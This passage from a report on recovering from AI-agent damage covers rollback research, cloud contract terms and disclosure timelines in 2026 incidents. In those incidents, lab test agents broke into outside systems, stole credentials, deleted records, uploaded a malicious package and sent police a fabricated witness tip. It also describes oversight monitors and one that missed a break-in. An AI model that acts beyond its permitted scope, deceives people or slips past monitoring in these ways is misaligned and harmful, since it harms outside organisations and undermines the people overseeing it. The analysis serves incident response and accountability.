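| Compensating action | Bookings, payments and false entries, in part | No offsetting action exists | Not applicable |

None of these methods makes leaked data secret again or recalls a message that someone has read. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classes such actions as non-compensable and would require explicit permission before an agent takes one. Once the agent has acted, the operator can only limit the consequences by replacing exposed passwords, telling the people affected and sending corrections.

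### What sets the recovery time

For methods that copy data, the minimum time is the amount of data divided by the copying speed. Two terabytes at 200 megabytes per second take about 167 minutes. The other steps can easily double that. Suppose staff need 30 minutes to notice the damage and an hour to work out what happened and choose which point in time to restore to. After copying, replaying 100 gigabytes of log at 50 megabytes per second takes another 33 minutes, and checking the result takes an hour. The total is 350 minutes, or nearly six hours. Doubling the copying speed would save 83 minutes, less than a quarter of the total.

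Grigorev's nightly test counts the rows in one table, which shows that the database opens and contains something, but it would not detect false data. Lemkin's agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, which would have passed a row count.

A platform can avoid most of the copying. Neon's branches refer to data already in storage, so creating one takes almost the same time whatever the size of the database. Another approach reverses only the harmful changes and keeps the legitimate ones. *Ancora* (2025) tests this on web applications after an intrusion. Recovery from 1,000 malicious database operations took nine seconds on average across eight applications, and 46 seconds in the slowest. These times cover rolling back the data and replaying the legitimate operations, but not identifying the malicious ones, which somebody has to do first. That may be easier with an agent than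 with an intruder if the agent has its own credential, because the platform's log then separates its commands from everyone else's.

### Research on undo for agents

An agent may act on several services in one task, so restoring one database may undo only part of its work. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, the information it has gathered so far, from its effects on the world. Software can always return the context to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the effects. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and says that undoing outside effects such as payments is even rarer.

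*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the saga. It logs every tool call and pairs tools with others that reverse them. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, the system first retries, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works backwards through the log, cancelling the hotel and then the flight with the confirmation numbers from the original bookings. On two sets of test tasks, the system was at least 1.5 to 8 times better in time and in the amount of text the model processed than systems in which a language model plans the recovery. However, if it finds no reversing tool for an action, it assumes that the action had no side effects. This is false for a sent email, so the system could report a complete rollback even though the message has already been delivered.

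Replit's rollback resets both the data and the agent's memory to the checkpoint, so the agent has no record of its mistake and might repeat it. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores context and environment together, but it keeps information from the failed attempt for the next attempt.

Agents can also attempt repairs that nobody has programmed in advance. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 test scenarios in which an agent has already caused harm on a Linux desktop. For each one, a language model proposed ten recovery plans, and a small model trained on 1,130 human comparisons chose between them. Human judges preferred the result to that of the unaided agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 67% of the time. This measures which recovery people liked better, not how much of the harm each one repaired. Pairs of raters agreed on which plans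 were good only slightly more often than chance. In one scenario, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who has access and posts the file in the right place, but colleagues who have already opened the file still know what it contained.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) covers 38 products and open-source tools for running agents, and 12 research prototypes. It found 128 public reports of someone using a recovery feature on real work. The feature fully recovered the run in 19 of them, partly in 54 and not at all in 45; ten were unclear. Rollback fully succeeded in one of 15 reports. In one failure, undoing a bad edit in the coding tool Aider also erased the user's own uncommitted work. None of the 38 tools in use offered compensation for an agent's outside effects, and Hapuarachchi found no public report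 of use outside tests for any of the prototypes built for recovery.

Those counts are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users is posts on GitHub's public bug trackers, where people write when something has broken. AI models also did the initial classification, although Hapuarachchi checked every label. The study is still a good reason for operators not to treat an agent's own undo feature as their backup.

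### What a platform could honestly promise

A platform could promise recovery within an hour for some events and within several hours for others, and make no promise for the rest. The figures below are estimates based on the cases and calculations above.

| Event | Reasonable promise, counted from the customer's request |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes a whole volume or database through the platform, and the customer asks within the soft-delete period | Restoration within an hour, with no data lost |
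| An agent damages data inside a database that has a change log | Restoration within an hour where the platform can branch; otherwise a time that depends on size, about three and a half hours for 2 TB |
| Only the platform's internal disaster copy survives | An answer within two hours on whether a copy exists and how old it is; restoration within about a day as a target |
| Every recovery window has passed | None |
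| The agent has leaked data, sent messages or made payments | No restoration time; a list of the agent's calls to the platform within hours, so that the operator can begin corrections |

Recovery time has to be counted from the customer's request, because a platform usually can't tell a mistaken deletion from an intended one. For the same reason, the platform's promise for damage inside a database covers only copying data and replaying changes. The customer has to choose the restore point and check the result.

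The promise about disaster copies is the least certain. Railway recovered the data in half an hour once the right person was involved, and AWS took most of a day. Two cases are too few to support a guarantee, and a platform that wanted to offer one would need to practise such recoveries and publish the times. The two-hour answer is easier to justify because support staff only need to look up which copies exist. AWS did this in 40 minutes in the middle of the night, though for a customer who had just paid for faster support.

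All of these figures assume that few customers need restorations at once. A fault in a popular agent could damage many databases on the same day. If a platform's storage can supply ten gigabytes per second for restorations, it can run 50 at a time at 200 megabytes per second each. If 500 customers each had two terabytes to restore, the last would get their data back after about 28 hours, even if the platform made no mistakes. To be honest about recovery times, a platform should therefore state how many simultaneous restorations its promise covers, or say openly that the promise excludes mass events.

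## What cloud service contracts promise

Cloud providers' standard contracts promise uptime, the share of a month in which a service responds. They rarely promise to restore lost data, let alone by a deadline. This gap may not matter much when a data centre fails, because the data often comes back with the service. But when an agent deletes a database, the service keeps running, so the data is lost without breaking the uptime promise.

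### How an uptime promise works

The *Amazon RDS Service Level Agreement* (2024), which covers the AWS service that runs databases for customers, is typical of service-level agreements. AWS promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep monthly uptime at or above 99.95% for a database with a standby in a separate location and 99.5% for a single one. A customer can claim a credit whenever uptime falls short, even if AWS made those efforts. Uptime is 100% minus the percentage of unavailable minutes in the month, and a minute counts as unavailable only if every attempt to connect to the database fails during it.

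The credit is a percentage of what the customer paid for the affected database that month. It is 10% if uptime was below the promised level but at least 99%, 25% if it was at least 95% but below 99%, and 100% if it was below 95%.

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a promise of 99.95% uptime allows 21.6 minutes of downtime. Suppose a fault at AWS takes a database down for 30 hours. Uptime is then 690 of the month's 720 hours, or 95.83%, which earns a credit of 25%. If the customer paid $500 for the database that month, the credit is $125. An outage of more than 36 hours would push uptime below 95% and raise the credit to the full $500, which is the maximum even if the database stayed down for the rest of the month. The credit doesn't depend on the customer's losses, so a shop that missed $20,000 of orders gets the same $125 as a hobbyist who lost nothing.

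The customer also has to claim the credit. AWS requires a support case that has a set phrase in the subject line and includes the time of each outage, the database's identifier and logs of the failed requests. If the claim is incomplete, the customer gets no credit. AWS normally deducts the credit from later RDS bills, and the credit is the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy" unless the wider contract provides otherwise.

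Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) and Supabase's *Service Level Agreement* work in much the same way. Supabase is a database host that many people use with coding agents.

| Provider | Promised monthly uptime | Downtime allowed in 720 hours | Credit on a $500 bill after 30 hours down | Deadline for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, RDS with a standby | 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | $125 | End of the second billing cycle after the incident |
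| Railway, enterprise contract | 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes | $125 | 72 hours after the customer discovers the outage |
| Supabase, enterprise plan | 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | $150 | 30 days after the end of the month |

Contract terms can reduce these sums. Supabase limits credits to 20% of what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months, so a new customer that has paid $500 would get $100 instead of $150. It also excludes outages at its suppliers, including AWS. Railway's 72 hours are short for a small team that may spend all of them trying to restore its service.

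Many smaller customers have no uptime promise. In bpsystem's thread *SLA that Railway offers*, a Railway employee confirms that the company's Pro plan does not include one. After a major outage on 19 May 2026, Pro customer youngsuk-kim asked for credits or a refund in *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*, because production systems had been completely offline. Railway's automated assistant answered that refunds were at the company's discretion and suggested a support tier for customers who spend $5,000 a month. Staff apologised for the automated reply but gave the same answer on credits. Appwrite, another host, does commit to 99.5% uptime on its Pro plan in its *Uptime Service Level Agreement*.

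Railway publishes uptime figures for everyone, but its method can make them look better than a customer's own experience. According to Railway's *Incident Management*, a partial outage counts for 30% of its length, the average covers 91 days, and an incident starts when Railway posts it. Thirty hours of partial outage would count as nine and give a published uptime of 99.59%. If an agent deleted one customer's database, the figure would presumably not change, because no part of Railway would have failed.

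### Why a deletion by an agent earns no credit

A deleted database does not count as down under AWS's terms, which count failed connections only to a "running" database and assume 100% availability for any part of the month in which the database was not running. If an agent deletes an RDS database on the tenth of the month, AWS treats it as 100% available for the remaining days. A database that an agent has emptied but not deleted also counts as available, because it still accepts connections. Supabase defines downtime as a period when permitted users generally cannot read or write, so an emptied database that they can still read and write is not down under its terms either.

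Some deletions do cause downtime as the contracts define it, for example when a damaged database refuses all connections, but then the exclusions apply. AWS excludes problems that result from "any voluntary actions or inactions from you" or from the customer's "equipment, software or other technology". AWS's *Amazon Aurora DSQL Service Level Agreement*, which covers another of its databases, has the same two exclusions. Supabase excludes outages that follow customers' changes to the structure of their database and, for file storage, customers' own deletions through the API. Railway gives credits only for "defects with the Railway Services".

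A customer could reasonably argue that a deletion nobody asked the agent to make was not "voluntary", but this would probably not help. If the agent is software, the exclusion for the customer's software applies. If it is more like an employee or contractor, the customer is still responsible, because the AWS *Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused the activity by breaching the agreement. Supabase's *Terms of service* (2025) make customers responsible for any use of their credentials "with or without Customer's knowledge or consent". That wording covers an agent's use of a token it finds in an unrelated file, as happened at PocketOS.

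In the worked example, the exclusion reduces the credit from $125 to nothing.

The answer is less certain when the agent belongs to the platform. In johanstivenrengifo's thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a Railway customer reports asking the platform's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent allegedly deleted the database and the disk that held its data, then set up an empty replacement. Railway's staff did not reply in the thread, and the customer marked it as solved, so the cause is unconfirmed. If the account is right, an enterprise customer could argue that the agent was a defective part of Railway's service. The customer might then win a credit for the hours of downtime, but it would not cover the lost data.

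### Response times are not recovery times

Paid support plans often set a deadline, but usually for the first reply rather than a fix. For an urgent problem, Supabase aims to respond within 24 hours on its Team plan and within one hour on its enterprise plans, but it gives no deadline for solving the problem. Railway has offered to acknowledge outages within one hour for Business Class customers, who must spend $5,000 a month.

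Railway calls these targets service-level objectives (SLOs). An SLO is a goal, and a customer normally gets nothing if the provider misses it. Railway's automated assistant seems to have mixed up SLOs and SLAs. It told youngsuk-kim that Business Class included formal SLAs, but the employee who answered bpsystem offered SLOs on that tier and said that enterprise customers could negotiate a contractual SLA.

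A customer can get a response from support and still wait a long time for recovery. In *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026), a customer blamed Railway's agent for a missing volume and asked staff to find it after the May outage. Staff sent a standard message about the outage, then replied personally that they had escalated the case. The customer later reported seven days of downtime with no update. Staff then found that the 433 MiB of data was still on the volume and that the outage had corrupted the database's change log, so the agent had probably not caused the loss.

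The repair instructions began with a manual backup, which the customer's hobby plan did not allow. The repair command also failed because it had to run under a different user account. Railway could have met a one-hour response target and still left the website down for a week.

A fast response can still be valuable if it contains the right information. In its first reply to Grigorev, AWS confirmed that a snapshot existed, though it had promised him only a reply, not an answer about his data.

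Buying a separate backup product does not necessarily add a recovery deadline. AWS also uses monthly uptime to measure its commitment for AWS Backup, a service that creates and manages backups. Customers can claim a credit if the service is unavailable for too long, but the uptime commitment does not set a deadline for restoring a particular database.

### Who is responsible for the lost data

Cloud companies describe the division of work as *shared responsibility*. The provider secures the infrastructure, and the customer secures what it puts there. In SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case recall that early customers often assumed the provider would also protect their data, and that Amazon tried to correct them.

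AWS requires customers to protect and back up their content. Railway also makes its enterprise customers responsible for backups, and says its service is not intended to be "the sole repository" of their data. AWS promises reasonable measures to help customers secure their content against accidental loss. This is the nearest it comes to a duty to protect the data itself, but it disclaims any warranty that content will not be "lost or altered".

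If a customer sued over lost data, it would face limits on what it could recover:

- AWS excludes liability for the value of the customer's content and for lost profits. It caps other claims at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, which is $6,000 at $500 a month.
- Railway excludes liability for the "loss, interruption, delay or recovery of any data" and has a similar cap. Neither limit applies to fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

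The exception for gross negligence might help a customer whose provider was extremely careless, but it would be hard to use against a provider that had documented the danger, as Railway had when antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume. National law may also override some of these limits, particularly for consumers.

Companies that provide AI agents have similar terms. Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, a user who lets Cursor automatically run code accepts all the risks, including system outages and data loss. Anysphere caps its liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

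Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have the same cap and make the user responsible for all "Actions" that Claude takes. Anthropic also tells users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. Confirming a deletion is useful only beforehand, so the user would have to approve each destructive step. That is sensible, but people who leave an agent to work alone don't do it. Both companies have separate contracts for business customers, such as Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, and those terms may differ.

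The operator may also have to pay for harm to others. AWS requires customers to cover its losses from third-party claims about their use of its services, as far as the law allows. If an operator's agent running on AWS breaks into a stranger's system and the stranger sues AWS, AWS could pass its legal costs and any damages on to the operator. The cap on liability doesn't apply to this obligation, so the operator could owe AWS much more than AWS could owe the operator.

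### Whether customers should bear the loss

The best argument for these terms is that the customer controls most of the risk and is the only one who knows what the data is worth. The customer chooses the agent, what it can access and how many backups to keep. Suppose a business has a 1% chance each year of losing a database worth $50,000. Its expected loss is $500 a year, so an independent nightly backup for $120 a year is worth buying if it removes most of the risk. For a hobby project worth $2,000, the expected loss is only $20 a year, so the same backup is not worth buying.

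A hobbyist's database and a business's database may look the same to a platform, with the same size and price. If the platform had to compensate both owners in full, it would need to raise its prices for both. The hobbyist would pay for protection they don't need, and the business would have less reason to restrict its agent. The platform would also have to investigate whether a customer had lost valuable data or had deleted it on purpose to claim the money.

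However, a customer can price the loss only if it knows how likely the loss is, and that depends partly on the platform's decisions. A customer who assumes that backups survive the deletion of a database will underestimate the risk if the platform deletes both together. Nor can a customer account for disaster copies it cannot see. Even the platform's staff may not know what they can recover. According to Tom's Hardware, PocketOS's first exchanges with Railway suggested that the data was permanently lost.

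Platforms also serve different users now. Abdelwahab writes that many people now come to Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than that of the platform's original users, who were mostly engineers. He concedes that this is stretching the assumptions behind its API. Railway's *Terms of Service* come with a summary that includes instructions for agents to consult the full text before drawing conclusions about rights and obligations. A company that designs its service for agents can reasonably expect some of them to send destructive commands by mistake.

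Some precautions are also much cheaper for the platform. If storing a database costs $30 a month, keeping it for 48 hours after deletion costs about $2. However careful the customer is, only the platform can add a deletion delay to its own API, and only its staff can search its disaster-recovery copies.

The argument from control is therefore convincing as a reason for customers to bear the financial loss when their own agents delete data. It doesn't justify a platform in deleting the data permanently right away, or in refusing to check for a surviving copy. A contract could require the platform to delay permanent deletion and to check for a copy, while leaving the customer to bear the loss if no copy exists.

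Writing in SiliconANGLE, Vellante and Case argue for replacing shared responsibility with what they call shared accountability. They say the parties need to settle what an agent may do, who has the power to stop it, who holds the evidence of its actions and who bears the cost. The service-level agreements of AWS, Railway and Supabase cover payment in detail, but none requires the provider to tell a customer whether a copy of deleted data survives.

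### Stronger contracts and insurance

None of those three agreements sets a deadline for restoring deleted data or includes specific terms for losses that AI agents cause. Large customers may have better terms in private contracts, since Railway is willing to negotiate service-level agreements with them. Financial regulation also requires more of some companies that supply banks.

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a product feature that Railway could in principle remove. Railway reserves the right to change its service, but only if the changes do not "materially limit or adversely affect" what it provides to the customer. An enterprise customer could argue that going back to immediate deletion would break this condition. The customer would still have difficulty getting compensation for lost data because of the exclusion described above.

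A contract can also guarantee a retention period directly. AWS promises that for 30 days after a customer closes its account, it will not remove the customer's content because of the closure, and it lets customers who have paid their bills retrieve their content. AWS makes exceptions, including for some accounts that it closes itself. The promise covers the end of a contract, so it does not help a customer whose agent deletes a database in an active account. But it shows that a large provider can commit to keeping data after a customer has stopped using the service. A similar clause for deleted databases would give customers a contractual right to soft delete, which is otherwise only a setting.

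Cyber insurance can also pay for restoring data and for income lost during an outage, but whether it covers damage caused by an agent depends heavily on the policy's wording. Some coverage applies only after a security breach, and an incident involving an operator's own agent with a valid credential may not count as one. Coverage for accidental "system failure" is a better fit, although an insurer might still dispute whether a system that carried out a valid command had failed.

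Cover for lost income also tends to start only after a waiting period. If that period is 12 hours, a 30-hour outage leaves 18 hours insured. An operator would need to check whether the insured period ends when a reduced service resumes, since a business can be back online with months of records missing. It should also check whether the policy pays to recreate data by hand when no backup exists.

An insurer that pays such a claim may try to recover the money from the platform. It generally does this by taking over the operator's legal rights, so the exclusions and caps in the operator's contract also apply to the insurer. The insurer would then bear most of the cost and pass it on to operators through their premiums, and the platform would have little financial reason to change its deletion defaults.

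## Damage to outsiders who were told late: Hugging Face and the Anthropic incidents

Cloud contracts bind a platform and its customer, so they are little help to an organisation damaged by a stranger's agent. That organisation may never learn what happened unless the operator tells it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had reached outside systems. Each company was both developer and operator, so it held the fullest record of what its agents had done. The affected organisations had only their own logs, and several had noticed nothing.

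### Hugging Face: five days without a source

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers to Saturday 11 July. The agents spread through several Hugging Face systems on Sunday, and by Monday 13 July they had turned back to OpenAI's own network.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had already rebuilt the affected servers, replaced those credentials and reported the incident to the police. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. The company was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer's data.

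Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had carried out the intrusion, but it did not know whose. It suggested that the agent ran on either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, because the models belonged to OpenAI, which was running them internally with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI did not know this on 16 July either. On 19 July an internal security alert flagged unusual activity in its network. Its staff traced the activity to agents in a test, and on 20 July they connected those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face's public notice probably made that connection easier to draw. On 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement.

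Two days from alert to notice is fast, but the eight weeks before that are harder to defend. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using internet access it was not supposed to have. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after agents caused an outage, but those leading the response did not understand the significance of what the other team had seen. They fixed the faults they knew about, and testing resumed. OpenAI now concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs. It also found that the monitoring it already used on other work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

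Public criticism focused on OpenAI's later delay in explaining what had happened. On 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions. By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page report, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure. Even then, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some information.

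The slow explanation probably mattered less to Hugging Face, which was working with OpenAI directly, than to others who did not yet know that the agents had reached them. OpenAI's post of 21 July named only Hugging Face as a victim. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. They had relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it would keep notifying the owners of the services. The people whose accounts were used usually do not own the service, so they might still depend on it to pass the message on.

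According to the August account, agents had copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same site. Hugging Face's first notice did not include this detail. To recover, the company would have to find and remove that copy as well as close off the intruder's access.

### Anthropic's evaluations: break-ins that the victims had missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified break-ins at three organisations, the earliest dating from April. It sent notices on Monday 27 July and published its account on Thursday 30 July. By then it had managed to reach two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

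In the worst incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Its public account in July had not mentioned any deletion, although the affected company may have heard about it privately.

Late notice can make a recoverable deletion permanent. Anthropic does not say which incidents date from April, but if this was one of them, the company heard about it 88 to 117 days later. A database with Replit's default seven-day history would have lost the relevant period long before then. Even the monthly backups that Railway keeps for 89 days would almost certainly have expired. Anthropic has not said whether the company had older copies or recovered the records.

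The number of victims also depends on who is counted. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, without notice from Anthropic. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic counts this company among the three organisations, and it gave PyPI's staff information to help them trace the package. In July it did not say whether it had told the owners of the other 14 systems. In September it wrote that it had notified "all affected parties", which may or may not include those owners.

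A fourth break-in came to light in August. While collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed. In these transcripts, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 September but did not say when it had told the victims, who had gone at least six months without knowing. It says it used an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. It then ran a much wider search, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first pass had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe.

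Haste also affected the explanation. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, and said the models had seemed to believe that everything they reached was part of a simulation. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims, because the models had tended to dismiss considerable evidence that the systems were real. The risk of getting a fast disclosure wrong applies mainly to statements about causes. An organisation that has just suffered a break-in needs to know which systems the agent entered, when, and what it took or changed, and an operator can send that information before it explains the cause.

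### Philadelphia: a false tip and an 81-day wait

Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. Anthropic's instructions had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

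According to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told them on 7 October. They found it, marked as spam, only after this notice. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* adds that Anthropic told the police it would publish a report on Friday, 9 October. The police asked the company to strengthen its safeguards so that similar incidents could not affect city systems without the city's knowledge.

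The "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" that they called unacceptable was two delays. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. The second delay is shorter but harder to excuse, because the police needed only the date, the page and the text of the message.

Anthropic told other agencies in the same week. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the company notified the US State Department on 8 October about the 20 visa applications that a model in testing had submitted through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. The police heard two days before Anthropic published its report, and the State Department one day before. This suggests that the company timed its notices around the publication date, though it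 may also have needed the time to work out which agencies its models had contacted.

Anthropic writes in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour to be much less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than the earlier break-ins.

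On the known facts, the impact was minimal. But that perspective concerns what an act reveals about the model, and police have different priorities. A false witness statement may reveal little new about Claude and still waste a detective's week or upset a family. Anthropic said in September that it had found no other case as severe as the break-ins. That could be true even if there was a false tip that nobody in Philadelphia knew about. A lab that searches mainly for dramatic behaviour can overlook people who have suffered smaller harms.

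### Where the time went

| Incident | Act | Lab makes the discovery | Lab tells the victim | Act to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 21 July | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | 85 to 114 days for the earliest | 3 days |
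| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 6 to 8 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |

In every case, most of the delay came before the lab knew what its agents had done. The labs already had the records they needed to find out, including the models' commands and written reasoning, but had not looked at them closely enough. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished.

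The push that finally led the labs to investigate often came from outside. Anthropic began its July review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and its staff found the January break-in while preparing material for METR. OpenAI fits this pattern only partly, since its own alert started its investigation. But that alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's network. The intrusion into Hugging Face had started eight days earlier, and no alarm at OpenAI had led anyone to Hugging Face. Anthropic may have found the Philadelphia tip through monitoring it had widened after the summer's break-ins.

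Both labs can say in their defence that they came forward voluntarily within days of discovery. Anthropic calls its July review proactive, and in one sense it was, because no victim had complained. The two organisations it reached might never have found out otherwise. Hugging Face had not identified OpenAI when OpenAI came forward. Disclosure can also harm the lab that makes it. ABC News reports that the Hugging Face incident led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. A lab that expects to suffer for whatever it finds has a reason to search less.

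This is a good argument for treating honest reports leniently, but a much weaker defence of the total delay, because a lab that seldom checks its records can still report promptly whenever it finds something. Suppose agents from two labs break into strangers' systems on 1 March. The first lab reviews its transcripts every week, finds the break-in on 6 March and takes five days to tell the victim. The second reviews them twice a year, finds the break-in on 30 June and tells the victim the same day. The second lab looks faster if the delay is measured from discovery, but its victim waited 121 days, compared with ten for the first lab's victim.

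Voluntary disclosure also lets the lab decide what is severe enough to mention, how much detail to give and when. The US government has since become less willing to accept this. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes a new federal reporting requirement that followed Anthropic's October disclosure.

### What the victims could do without notice

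Hugging Face did most of the technical work without knowing the source. Its systems had recorded more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, and it used AI to reconstruct the sequence in hours, which it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A small business would have struggled to do the same.

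Before OpenAI identified itself, Hugging Face could not find out why it had been attacked, whether the intruder had kept copies of its data or whether another attack was coming, so it had to prepare for a criminal. It also could not ask the operator to stop the agents, which remained active in OpenAI's network until 19 July. After OpenAI identified itself, it could add its own evidence to Hugging Face's investigation, and Hugging Face could plan for a test that had gone wrong.

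Until Anthropic reached them in July, the two organisations did not know they had been broken into, so they had no reason to replace the stolen credentials, check their databases for changes or warn their users. A stolen password generally works until someone changes it. Anthropic had stopped its tests on 23 July, so its agents were no longer using the credentials over the weekend before it sent the notices. But the organisations had been exposed for much longer than that weekend, and their access records from the time of the break-in may no longer have existed by the time they had a reason to read them.

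PyPI did not need notice to remove the malicious package, because its security systems could recognise harmful code regardless of who had uploaded it. But removal could not undo earlier installations, and the owners of the affected systems needed to know that they had run the package.

The Philadelphia police could have deleted the tip at any time, but they had no reason to search for it. If the tip had reached a detective, it would have looked like a vague message from a possible witness, and the detective would have had to decide whether to follow it up with no way of knowing that a model had made up the memory from the details on the page. The police have not explained why the tip went to spam, so it is unclear whether a similar message would too. Without notice, they also could not check whether the same source had sent anything else.

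### What the labs have changed

The labs have mostly changed how they detect and stop harmful actions. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Alerts go straight to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Those rules address the failure in early July, when the people in charge of the response did not understand what colleagues had already seen.

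Anthropic has built a system that monitors high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact transcript reviews to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the models continuously and to end any test in which a model exceeds its permitted scope.

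Later reviews are not a reliable backup for live monitoring. When Anthropic tried its new transcript monitors on the three main break-ins, the monitors missed the one that involved PyPI, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the behaviour as causing no real harm. The live blocking system reliably caught this behaviour, which is encouraging, but Anthropic designed that system after the incidents and knew what it had to catch.

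*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent those tests from producing another false tip. It doesn't cover employees' ordinary use of agents, which also led to unintended actions described in Anthropic's October report.

The changes to notification are much smaller. In September Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. That would inform the public and other researchers, but website owners cannot tell from a report that withholds names whether an agent has been on their site. Anthropic also asks its testing partners to alert a person when a model leaves its permitted scope, but does not mention alerting the owner of the system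 the model has reached. OpenAI's staff should pause the agents within 30 minutes of receiving a severe alert unless they have shown that it is false, but OpenAI has published no deadline for telling the owner of an affected system.

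## Breach-notification and cyber-incident law

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to notify the organisations whose systems their agents had entered. Laws in many countries give companies less choice after a computer incident. Breach-notification laws protect the people whose personal data a company holds, while cyber-incident laws protect investors or the services a country depends on. Both require whoever held the data or ran the damaged system to report the incident. This works tolerably well, at least in Europe, when an agent deletes its own operator's database, but when an agent breaks into another organisation's system, the duty to report falls on the victim.

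### What counts as a breach under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers *personal data*, meaning any information about an identifiable person, such as a customer's name next to a booking but not a list of spare parts. A *personal data breach* is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to its unauthorized disclosure, so a breach can occur without theft.

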